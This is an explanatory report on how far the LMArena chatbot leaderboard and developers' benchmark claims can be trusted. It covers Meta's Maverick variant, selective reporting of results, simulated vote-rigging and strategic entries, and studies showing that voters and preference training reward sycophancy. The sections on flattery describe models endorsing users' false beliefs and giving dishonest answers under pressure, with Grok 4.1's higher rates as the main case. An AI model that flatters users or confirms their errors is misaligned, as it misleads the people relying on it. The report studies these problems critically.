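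Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model it submitted was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the downloadable version to the ranking. That version came 32nd, The Decoder (2025) reported on April 12. It ranked below older models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

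The drop from second to 32nd was less severe than it sounds, because many models on the board had similar scores. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places the released version 15th of 101 models on a general capability index at the time, roughly the top seventh. Its Arena rank was similar, since Arena had ranked more than 200 models by then. Maverick was a respectable model for its time, but anyone who chose it because it was second on Arena got a different version from the one voters had liked.

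More votes couldn't have corrected this mistake, because voters would still have been judging the experimental version. The drop also doesn't measure how much Meta gained from testing 27 variants, because Meta had also customized the winning entry for conversation.

### Arena's rules in 2026

After the Maverick affair, Arena announced that it would update its policies, and it has since changed several. Under its rules, last updated on April 30, 2026, a developer can still get a public score shortly before a model's general release. But the developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and publicly promise to release it within two weeks. If Arena finds that the tested and released versions differ, it removes the model from the ranking until it has tested the released version.

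Arena now applies the preliminary label for scores from anonymous testing more broadly than it first planned. In its 2025 reply, it intended the label only for developers that tested more than 10 models in parallel, with a threshold of 2,000 new votes. The current rule covers more models but doesn't specify a number of votes. The label protects buyers from scores that were high by luck, such as the 11 points in Arena's simulation, but it has no effect on the 47 points in the other example, which new votes would confirm.

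Developers may still test several private variants, limited only by the capacity of Arena's system. They receive the conversations along with the results, and they can withdraw a variant before the test ends. This leaves most of the paper's five recommendations unmet.

| Recommendation by Singh and colleagues | Arena's rules as of April 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every variant's score permanently | Results of private tests go only to the developer | No |
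| Set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time | No fixed limit | No |
| Remove equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Removal depends on availability, newer versions, and price and score, with no balancing between groups | No |
| Choose pairs that reduce uncertainty in the scores fastest | Usually equal chances, with more battles for new and leading models | Partly |
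| List all models removed from battles | A public list records all retired models | Yes |

Arena also guarantees that at least 20% of battles are between two public models, which limits the share of battles that private tests can take up. Arena has a reason not to publish every private score. Developers use private tests to decide which version to finish, and some might stop testing on Arena if every failed experiment became public. Publishing only the number of variants would harm developers less and still let buyers see how many attempts were behind a score, but the rules don't require that either.

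### Choosing results for a launch announcement

Developers have even more freedom on their own launch pages, where they choose the benchmarks, the competitors and the test conditions. Suppose two equally good models each have an even chance of winning on any of ten independent benchmarks. Each developer then has a 95% chance of winning at least three. If a developer publishes only those three, its model appears to win everything. Real benchmark results tend to rise and fall together, so the true probability is lower, but developers can also choose from many more than ten benchmarks.

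The choice of competitors can have the same effect. In its launch text, Meta presented Maverick as beating GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, although Gemini 2.5 Pro was already ahead of even the experimental version on Arena. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that an early version of Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, did better than GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several benchmarks. It did worse than OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An accurate chart could therefore show Behemoth in first place if it included only the first three competitors, or in last place if it included only the other three.

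Test conditions are harder for a reader to notice. Reiter (2025) reports that Alejandro Cuadron reran SWE-bench Verified on o1 and got much lower scores than OpenAI had published. Reiter concludes that OpenAI had adjusted the test in ways that were perhaps defensible but made comparisons with other companies' models meaningless. By the same best-of-*N* formula, if a developer tries ten reasonable ways of running a benchmark and the results have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the best will be about 3 points above the average. New votes gradually correct a lucky score on Arena, but a lucky benchmark result stays on the launch page, and readers won't learn that it was lucky unless someone repeats the test.

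The higher score from a favorable set-up may be the more relevant one if the web shop can buy the model with the same tools and settings. The shop can also compare the launch page with the one for the developer's previous model to see which benchmarks are missing. Developers sometimes have a good reason to drop a benchmark, as when OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified because of its faulty tasks. If the developer gives no reason and outside testers still use the benchmark, the shop should look up their result before buying.

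## How easily can votes and entries be manipulated?

Besides selective submission, someone who wants to promote a model on Arena can cast dishonest votes, enter extra models or choose prompts that favor that model. Researchers have tested these methods on copies of Arena's past votes, and the most effective combination raised a model by 45 places.

### Why a vote between two models can move a third

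Bradley–Terry fits all the scores together, so a model's score depends partly on how its opponents do against other models. In a made-up example, models A, B and C meet in 100 battles per pair. B beats A by 52 to 48, A beats C by 63 to 37, and B beats C by 60 to 40. Bradley–Terry ranks models by total wins when every pair has the same number of battles, so B leads A by 112 wins to 111, or about 2 points on Arena's scale.

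| Change | A's wins | B's wins | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 + 63 = 111 | 52 + 60 = 112 | B |
| Two voters switch from B to C | 48 + 63 = 111 | 52 + 58 = 110 | A |
| A copy of C joins and gets the same results as C | 48 + 63 + 63 = 174 | 52 + 60 + 60 = 172 | A |

Both changes put A in first place, although B still beats A head to head and nobody has changed a vote about A. The copy of C helps A because A does better against C than B does and now faces it twice as often.

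Both weaknesses are known from the Borda count, an election rule in which each voter ranks all the candidates and a candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below it. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work showing that Bradley–Terry rankings in effect follow the same rule. Supporters of candidate A can hurt rival B by ranking B below a candidate they like less. They can also nominate extra candidates against whom A does better than B. Political scientists have documented both tactics in the Pacific state of Kiribati, which uses the Borda count in some elections.

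An arena has another weakness because its voters also write the questions. If model A is unusually good at Hungarian, its supporters can help it rank higher by asking questions in Hungarian, even if they vote honestly. Fleisig and colleagues call this strategic prompting.

### How few votes can decide first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. They didn't assume that anyone had cheated. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two was enough to swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In those two votes, the second-placed version had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

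Upsets like these have a large effect on scores. In a Bradley–Terry fit, a vote moves a score in proportion to the difference between the result and the predicted probability. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score about nine times as much as a win raises it.

The result mainly shows that the two models were practically tied. It doesn't mean that two careless voters often change the leader, because the researchers searched for the most influential votes, and random mistakes would rarely fall on exactly those two. Even when rankings took confidence intervals into account, the sole leader in some arenas lost that status after the researchers removed a small fraction of the votes.

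Sports rankings can also depend on a few results. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games swapped the top two teams. MT-bench was much more stable, and changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes. Huang and colleagues think this is probably because MT-bench uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. But it compared only six models, so its leader may simply have been further ahead.

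### What dishonest votes could achieve

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), Min, Pang and colleagues simulated manipulation using about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. Waiting for a favored model to appear and then voting for it is inefficient, because each model took part in only about 1% of battles. With 20,000 new votes, voting only in those battles raised models by about 4 places on average, while voting strategically in every battle raised them by about 10. The favored model rose 5 or 6 places even when it appeared in none of the new battles.

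According to the paper's abstract, hundreds of votes can improve a model's ranking. That is plausible where scores are close together, but the 20,000-vote simulations mostly promoted older, low-ranked models such as Vicuna-7B.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study whose researchers worked with Arena's developers, estimates how many votes it would take to change the top of the ranking. In their simulation, it took 696 dishonest votes to move a Gemini model from second place to first, and 3,127 to move a Claude model from fifth to first. Because the favored model rarely appears, the manipulator would have to enter about 45,000 prompts to cast enough votes in the first case and 206,000 in the second.

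Fleisig and colleagues added up to 10,000 strategic votes to a set of just over 100,000 votes on 55 models. This moved models up by as many as 20 places, and 23 of the 55 rose by more than 10. Models in second to fourth place were harder to move, partly because they had been in more battles. Gains of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes, or 2% of the total.

The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. For the 9.2 million votes in Arena's text ranking, 2% would be 184,000. A new model's score is easier to move than this suggests, because it is based on far fewer votes. If a model normally wins about half its votes, 100 extra wins add about 8 points when it has 4,273 votes, as Gemini 4 Carbon had in mid-November, but only half a point when it has 72,099, as Claude Opus 4.6 had in September.

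Fleisig and colleagues found that the best predictor of how far strategic votes could raise a model's rank was the number of models within 50 points above it. Even a 50-point lead means winning only 57 votes in 100, so a retailer that considers only the top ten models is more exposed to manipulation than one that compares scores.

### Extra entries and favorable prompts

Fleisig and colleagues also tested adding ten copies of whichever rival helps a chosen model most. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th, though most were between 1 and 7 places. Strategic prompting also produced gains of up to 15 places. Reka Core, for example, rose from 33rd to 18th when the added battles were in Hungarian. Combining extra entries with strategic prompting produced the 45-place gain, but only nine models rose by more than 10 places.

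These simulations probably overstate what new entries and prompts would achieve, because the researchers copied existing battles instead of collecting new votes. If a model had been lucky against one rival, every copy of that rival repeated that lucky result. The 55 models form 1,485 possible pairs, so each pair had an average of about 67 votes, and a win rate based on 67 votes has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

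The same problem affects strategic prompting. The researchers chose each model's best language from about 40, some of which may have had as few as 20 battles. Models tended to gain more when their best language had fewer battles, as one would expect if luck played a part. New votes would average out much of that luck.

Even when nobody is cheating, a model's rank can depend on which other models are listed. Fleisig and colleagues compared the ranking with and without each family of models, such as the Claude models. Including a family could move an unrelated model by up to four places, and chance explained only some of these changes.

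A developer can also enter several copies of the same model. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, explain that each copy collects its own votes, which gives the developer another chance at a lucky score. This resembles picking the best private variant, except that all the copies are public. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies, it has 5 of the 14 entries and a 36% chance.

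The researchers prove that, with enough models and votes, entering another copy of a model helps any developer whose model has a realistic but uncertain chance of winning. In simulations based on Arena's scores from January 1, 2026, a single copy moved some models up by seven or more places. The gains were larger on boards with 30 or fewer votes per pair of models, such as those for coding and expert prompts. In 2025, Arena said that only its capacity limited the number of public and private entries, which left room for developers to enter copies.

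### Defenses and proposed fixes

Arena already had bot detection, limits on how fast users could send requests and checks for malicious users before the study with its developers, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs in January 2025. It also filters out some repeated prompts and arbitrary voters, as described earlier. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* gives a formula for how such defenses raise the cost of manipulation:

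cost = ⌈*N*/*m*⌉ × *c*<sub>account</sub> + *N* × *c*<sub>action</sub> + *c*<sub>preparation</sub>

Here *N* is the number of actions required, *m* is the number allowed per account, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of accounts. Without defenses, preparation makes up almost all of the cost, which the researchers estimated at $440. Suppose an account costs $2 and a manipulator needs 45,000 actions. With a limit of 50 actions per account, the accounts alone cost $1,800. With a limit of 10, they cost $9,000, but the site would also turn away many enthusiastic honest users.

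The site can also compare each user's votes with those of ordinary voters. This catches crude manipulation, but a manipulator can imitate ordinary voters by voting in line with the public ranking. The researchers suggest publishing slightly altered scores so that anyone who copies them stands out, but this would also make the ranking less accurate for buyers. They acknowledge that no defense can fully stop someone with enough money to hire many real people to vote.

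Min and colleagues tested a filter that discards votes for a model that was very unlikely to win. Even at the filter's strictest setting, their most effective manipulation strategies raised models by 6 or 7 places, compared with 9 or 10 at the loosest setting. Such a filter would also discard honest votes for unlikely winners, which can decide which model ranks first.

Checking voters doesn't help against extra entries or strategic prompting, because the votes may be sincere. Fleisig and colleagues know of no existing protection against either. They propose limiting similar entries and giving equal weight to groups of prompts, such as those in one language. They also tested a scoring rule that gives less weight to wins by lower-ranked models. Under this rule, the largest gain from extra entries fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 to 2.81.

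Hays and colleagues propose that developers rank their own models in advance. No model could then score higher than one its developer had ranked above it. Suppose a developer enters two identical copies of a model, X and Y, and ranks X above Y. If X scores 1,500 and Y scores 1,512, Y's score is lowered to 1,500. If X scores 1,512 and Y scores 1,500, both scores stand. The developer's best score is always X's score, so entering Y doesn't give the developer another chance at a lucky score.

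This rule would also lower the score of a good model whose developer had mistakenly ranked it below a worse one. The researchers therefore suggest a version that applies the cap only when the two models' confidence intervals overlap.

### Has anyone rigged Arena's votes?

None of these studies documents a real case of manipulation. The researchers used simulated votes or released data, and Fleisig and colleagues avoided testing their methods on the live site for ethical reasons. Some simulations include defenses, but none reproduces all of Arena's. The studies show that the scoring method is vulnerable, but they don't measure how many dishonest votes would get past Arena's checks today.

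In a note in the January 2025 study, Arena said it was not aware of any attempts to manipulate its ranking. That is weak evidence that there were none, because successful manipulation might go unnoticed.

Bettors, like developers, have a motive to manipulate votes. Polymarket Explorer's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* lists a bet on Arena's 2026 scores with $89,000 in trading volume. An anonymous forum user claimed to have made money by manipulating Arena's votes and betting on the ranking. Arena responded by pointing to its defenses, and the claim still appears to be unconfirmed.

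## Do voters prefer agreeable answers to correct ones?

Honest voters can also distort a ranking if they reward a model for agreeing with them when they are wrong. Suppose a customer believes that a shop accepts returns for 60 days, when the limit is 30. One model confirms the 60 days and another corrects the mistake. The customer may vote for the first model because they don't know the real limit, or because they like being told they are right.

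These two causes call for different remedies. With a copy of the returns policy, the customer could see the error but wouldn't welcome the correction any more. A stranger judging the answers wouldn't care whether the customer was right, but would still need the policy to tell which answer is correct.

| Voter | Sees the error? | Enjoys the agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer without the policy | No | Yes |
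| Customer with the policy | Yes | Yes |
| Stranger without the policy | No | Hardly |
| Stranger with the policy | Yes | Hardly |

Arena's voters are often like the customer without the policy, because they judge answers to their own prompts. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) draw a similar distinction between raters who find agreement supportive and raters who share the user's mistake. They conjecture, but didn't test, that models become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also choose between the answers.

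### Judging a misconception without the facts

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of the question. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which Anthropic had crowdworkers choose the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression like the one behind Arena's style control estimated how much each feature improved an answer's chance of being chosen when the others were equal.

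Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response crowdworkers chose, though not always the best. Truthfulness also improved a response's chances. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so agreeing with the user could raise an even chance to about 56% at most.

On Arena's scale, winning 56% of votes corresponds to a lead of about 42 points. But a model would gain that much only in battles where it agrees with the user and its rival doesn't. If that happened in one battle in ten, agreement would add about 4 points to its overall score, assuming Arena's voters behave like these crowdworkers.

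The researchers then tested people on 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, they prepared a correction with an explanation and a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception. Five crowdworkers chose between the two. The crowdworkers had not stated the misconception themselves and could not look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognize as false.

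Because these crowdworkers had little reason to enjoy an answer that agreed with someone else, the experiment mostly isolates the effect of errors that voters can't see. But the test was demanding, because the researchers generated 4,096 versions of each persuasive answer and kept the one that scored highest with a preference model. These models predict which answer people would choose, and developers use them in place of people when training chatbots.

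Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They compared a persuasive falsehood with a bare correction that gave no reason, such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", and the model scored the falsehood higher 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time.

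Adding voters makes the majority more accurate only if the typical voter is more likely than not to choose the correct answer. If each of five voters has a 60% chance of choosing it, independently of the others, the majority chooses it 68% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority chooses it only 32% of the time, and with thousands of votes the wrong answer would almost certainly win.

### Hearing that you were right

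People have more reason to enjoy agreement when they ask about their own conduct. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 11,587 prompts in which people asked for personal advice or described something they had done or planned to do. On average, the models endorsed the users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% appears to be a difference in percentage points. On general requests for advice, for example, humans endorsed the action in 39% of cases, and the models' average was 48 points higher.

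Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. The tests took place between March and August 2025, according to their 2025 preprint, so the results don't describe the models on sale in late 2026. For the advice requests, the rates also exclude answers that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved, which left a median of only 885 of the 3,027 answers per model.

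Three experiments then tested how people react to such agreement. In the first two, with 804 and 801 participants, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read an answer that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

Participants rated the agreeable answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the agreeable chatbot 6% to 9% more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again. After the live chats, people with the agreeable chatbot considered themselves 25% more in the right about the conflict and were 10% less willing to make amends than people with the critical one.

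This is good evidence that people like agreement, but it doesn't measure how they vote. Each participant saw only one kind of answer, whereas an arena shows two side by side. There was also no neutral chatbot. In the live chats, one version had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Some participants had presumably behaved well but were condemned by the critical chatbot anyway, so they had good reason to prefer the agreeable one.

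Participants described the agreeable and critical chatbots as objective or fair about equally often. A user can therefore enjoy flattery without recognizing it, in which case both causes operate at once.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment closer to an arena, in which 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They were more likely than the others to feel that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to think it gave the most useful advice. An arena that asked voters which answer gave better advice might therefore get different votes from one that asked which answer they preferred.

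However, the most flattering model doesn't always win, even when users prefer flattery to bluntness. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants were less satisfied with a deliberately objective chatbot than with an ordinary one or either of two sycophantic ones. But the ordinary chatbot had the highest average ratings for satisfaction and trust. A developer that wants to please users may gain more by avoiding coldness than by adding praise.

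### How often agreement wins real votes

Experiments with chatbots built to flatter can't show how much agreement matters in ordinary votes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), a Meta study, examined existing choices between responses and found only a weak general preference for agreement. The choices came from Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, whose annotators were in five countries. Three of the researchers had helped create Community Alignment, so they had an interest in how it compared with the other two datasets.

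The researchers kept conversations in which the user made at least one claim. A language model judged whether each claim was valid and rated each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. The margin is the percentage of cases in which the preferred answer was more agreeable than the one it beat, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin, in points |
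|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Arena and HH-RLHF look the same once equally agreeable pairs are excluded. The more agreeable answer won about 59% of the remaining choices in both, compared with 52% in Community Alignment. These figures don't adjust for length or general quality, so some agreeable answers may have won for other reasons.

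Agreement is also often the right response. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the model confirmed a true statement, which isn't flattery.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
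| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that in about 20% of the Arena comparisons, the grader identified inappropriate agreement in only one of the two answers. Voters chose that answer 55% of the time. In 8.5% of the comparisons, only one answer challenged a valid claim, and voters chose the other answer 74% of the time. Arena's voters were thus much better at rejecting unjustified criticism than unjustified agreement. People often know when a model wrongly contradicts them, and they also dislike being contradicted, so both could contribute to this difference.

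Responses to invalid moral claims provide the strongest evidence against trusting Arena's votes on personal advice. Arena voters preferred the more agreeable answers by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable ones. An Arena user who writes that their sister deserved a cruel message is choosing between a model that takes their side and one that doesn't. Community Alignment's annotators were taking part in a project about differences in values, which may have encouraged them to consider the sister too.

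The two datasets also differ in their topics and in the choices they offer. Arena usually compares answers from two different models, whereas Community Alignment offers four answers to choose from. The contrast therefore shows that the preference for agreement varies between settings where people choose between answers, but not how much the margin would fall if Arena changed only its instructions or only its voters.

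The users' attitude also mattered. When Arena users made an invalid claim but seemed open to correction, voters slightly favored the less agreeable answers (a margin of −3.5 points). Users who signaled that they wanted validation preferred agreement more strongly, and they made up a larger share of the Arena data than of the other two datasets. For the retailer, a customer who asks "Have I got the deadline right?" may therefore judge the answer better than one who writes "I know my rights".

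Recruiting annotators doesn't eliminate the problem either. Among Community Alignment's annotators in the United States, the margin on invalid factual claims was +10.1 points, based on 375 comparisons. These annotators may not have recognized the errors, and someone who doesn't know that a claim is false has no reason to reject an answer that endorses it.

The grading is uncertain. Preferred answers were also more agreeable in all three datasets when two other language models repeated the grading, with Arena margins of 9.2 and 10.2 points. But any two of the graders agreed on which answer in a pair was more agreeable, or that neither was, in only 54% to 61% of cases. The overall direction is therefore more reliable than the figure for any one kind of claim. Whether a moral claim is "invalid" is also partly a value judgment.

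### Do voters check the answers?

Voters sometimes don't look for errors they could find. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 12,000 votes on models that search the web and cite their sources, collected between March and May 2025 through a separate section of Arena. Voters tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more citations.

To find out whether the citations had to be relevant to win votes, the researchers used a language model to compare claims with the cited web pages in about 800 conversations. They added the numbers of supporting, irrelevant and contradicting citations to a Bradley–Terry regression. The coefficient, which measures how strongly a feature is associated with winning votes, was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect in either direction.

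Voters apparently gave an irrelevant citation almost as much credit as a good one, even though they could have opened the cited page. The analysis is correlational, so answers with many citations may have been better in ways the regression didn't control for. Even so, a retailer shouldn't take an Arena voter's preference for an answer with many citations as evidence that the citations support what it says.

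Miroyan and colleagues also had three experts judge 100 of the comparisons. Leaving out ties, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, while random votes would have produced 50% agreement. With 100 cases, the margin of error is about 9 points. The researchers don't treat every disagreement as a mistake by the user, because only the person who wrote a prompt knows exactly what they wanted. This is an argument for letting the people who write the prompts vote, even though they have a stake in the answer.

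People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers and judged them again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. They were more consistent when they had first called one answer much better (74%) than when they had called it slightly better (59%). The task was different and the sample was small, but the result suggests that some of the disagreement between users and experts comes from unstable preferences rather than ignorance.

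*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) makes a broader argument from survey research, which shows that people routinely answer questions on which they have no real opinion. If the same happens when people compare chatbots, some votes contain no information about quality. Teaching those voters the facts or finding more agreeable wording wouldn't help, because they had no preference. Arena's votes on near-identical replies to greetings are a likely example.

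Surge AI gives a much harsher estimate. It reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, voters preferred an answer that treated a 9-inch round cake pan as the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. In another, the winning answer put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene. Surge blames voters who skim for two seconds and reward length, formatting and confidence.

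Surge sells human evaluation and training data to AI developers, so it gains if developers lose faith in unpaid voters. Its sample is also small. A random sample of 500 votes would have a margin of error of about 4 points either way, but Surge doesn't explain how it picked the votes, who reviewed them or how it treated ties. It also gives no data for the two-second figure. The cake-pan example shows that voters can miss an error they could have checked, but the 52% figure is poor evidence of how often they do.

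### How training can enlarge a small preference

A weak preference for agreement may hardly affect a ranking and still have a large effect on the models. Developers train on people's choices, and Arena gives them conversations from the private tests of their models. Shapira and colleagues analyze a standard form of this training, in which a preference model scores the answers and the chatbot learns to produce high-scoring ones more often:

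*p*<sub>new</sub>(*y*) ∝ *p*<sub>old</sub>(*y*) × e<sup>*β* × *r*(*y*)</sup>

Here *p*<sub>old</sub> and *p*<sub>new</sub> are the probabilities of an answer *y* before and after training, *r* is its score, and *β* is the strength of the training. The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side must be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a hypothetical chatbot endorses a user's false belief 20% of the time, and raters choose the agreeable answer over the correction in 56 of 100 comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, this gives the agreeable answer a score advantage of ln(56/44), or about 0.24. Training at strength *β* = 1 raises the rate of false agreement to 24%, while training at *β* = 10 raises it to 74%. If raters had favored the correction by the same small margin, training at *β* = 10 would have reduced false agreement to about 2%.

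Shapira and colleagues tested whether existing preference models score agreeable answers above correct ones. For each prompt containing a false belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. Training on preferences can therefore make a model more honest on some subjects and more flattering on others.

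A developer can correct for this by subtracting points from answers that endorse a false belief. That requires a reliable way to detect such answers, and a model may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

Automated judges can also introduce this bias, so a developer that stops using human votes can still train a sycophantic model by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with an automated judge whose instructions emphasized values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The researchers never asked for sycophancy, but some instructions rewarded answers that validated the user's views. Across 20 values they had selected for this risk, the model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the instructions emphasized the value and 36.9% when they emphasized its opposite.

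### When voters can judge the truth

Votes are the best guide to correctness when voters already know the answer or can check it quickly. A programmer, for example, can run two pieces of code and see which one works. Arena's voters also did fairly well on mathematics questions, presumably because many of them knew enough to spot a mistake.

Votes are less informative about correctness when a false answer is persuasive and takes effort to check, as with the hardest misconceptions and the irrelevant citations. Better-informed voters, reference material and more time would help in these cases. Recruiting a more representative group, as Prolific does for its HUMAINE ranking, changes whose preferences are counted but doesn't give voters the facts they need to check an answer.

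When a user wants a particular answer, as in a quarrel or a disputed refund, facts alone may not persuade them to vote for the correct one. An arena could have a second person judge the answers, or ask the user separately which answer is more accurate and which is more pleasant. But the second person may misunderstand what the user wanted, and a user who can't see an error will still misjudge which answer is more accurate.

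The retailer can combine these remedies more easily than a public arena can, because it has the returns policy and the order records. It could ask customers whether the support model was clear and polite, then have employees check the same answers against those documents. The customer who was promised 60 days would probably rate the model highly, while the employee would mark the answer wrong.

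## Are top-ranked models more flattering or less honest?

A customer who votes for the false 60-day answer adds only one vote to a model's total, so flattery can put a model at the top of a ranking only if it wins enough votes to outweigh everything else people like. New versions of xAI and OpenAI models have pleased users while becoming more sycophantic. A much larger study by the research company Prolific estimates how much flattery helps an answer win.

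### Grok 4.1 rises from 33rd to first

xAI released Grok 4.1 on November 17, 2025, in a version that reasons before answering and a faster one that doesn't. According to the launch announcement, xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the reasoning version took first place on Arena with 1,483 points and the faster one came second with 1,465. Their predecessor, Grok 4, ranked 33rd. The best model from any other developer was 31 points behind the leader. The lead didn't last, as VentureBeat's *Musk's xAI launches Grok 4.1 with lower hallucination rate on the web* reports that Google's Gemini 3 took over a few hours later with 1,501.

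xAI had trained Grok 4.1 for style, personality, helpfulness and alignment. These qualities have no answer key, so it used other AI models to grade the answers. It also tested early builds on its own users for two weeks. They preferred Grok 4.1 to the previous model 64.78% of the time, which would be a gap of about 106 points on Arena's scale.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports higher rates of sycophancy and dishonesty for Grok 4.1 than for Grok 4. In the sycophancy test, users suggest a wrong answer, for example that the missing element in sodium bicarbonate is nitrogen. The sycophancy rate was 7% for Grok 4, 19% for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 and 23% for the faster version. On MASK, which checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure to lie, the dishonesty rate was 43% for Grok 4, 49% for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 and 46% for the faster version.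 MASK has 1,000 questions, so the standard error of the difference between two rates is about 2 percentage points. The 6-point rise is unlikely to be chance, but the 3-point rise could be.

The card's text gives a different impression from its table. In the text, xAI writes that training the model to be honest and less sycophantic reduced dishonesty and sycophancy. That can be true if xAI was comparing Grok 4.1 with an earlier stage of the model's training, but a buyer who skipped the table would expect an improvement over Grok 4.

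The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* suggests that the push for emotional intelligence may have made the model more sycophantic. This is plausible, but agreement with factual mistakes can't have produced much of the rise on Arena. Suppose one Arena prompt in ten contained a wrong suggestion like the one about nitrogen. Agreeing with such suggestions 12 percentage points more often would affect 1.2% of battles. Even if all of those turned from losses into wins, the model would gain only about 8 points, and it actually gained more than 31. A warmer tone or more praise could have contributed more, but xAI's test doesn't measure those.

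The case shows that a model can rise to first place while becoming more sycophantic, but not that one caused the other, because xAI changed many things at once. xAI also reported fewer factual errors from the faster version when it could search the web, so a model can become more accurate in one respect and less honest in another.

### xAI's later results

xAI's next cards report much lower rates, but the tests changed along the way.

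| Model | Dishonesty | Sycophancy | Change in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | 7% | |
| Grok 4.1, reasoning | 49% | 19% | None |
| Grok 4.1, faster | 46% | 23% | None |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 4% | Modified version of MASK |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.67% | 0.01% | New scoring for MASK, internal sycophancy test |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.90% | 0.04% | None since Grok 4.5 |

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) compares the new model's dishonesty and sycophancy only with Grok 4's, so a reader of that card alone would miss the rise in between. Another test in the same card does include Grok 4.1. It measures how often a model goes along with a user's persistent delusions, and the rates were 4% for Grok 4, 8% for Grok 4.1 and 2% for Grok 4.20.

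xAI also added a broader sycophancy test. It took real conversations and made two versions of each, in which the user held opposite beliefs, for example that aliens are or aren't real. Grok 4.20's answers differed substantially in 35% of the pairs, compared with 36% for Grok 4. Training had apparently reduced how often the model gave in to a wrong answer without changing how much it adapted to a user's opinions.

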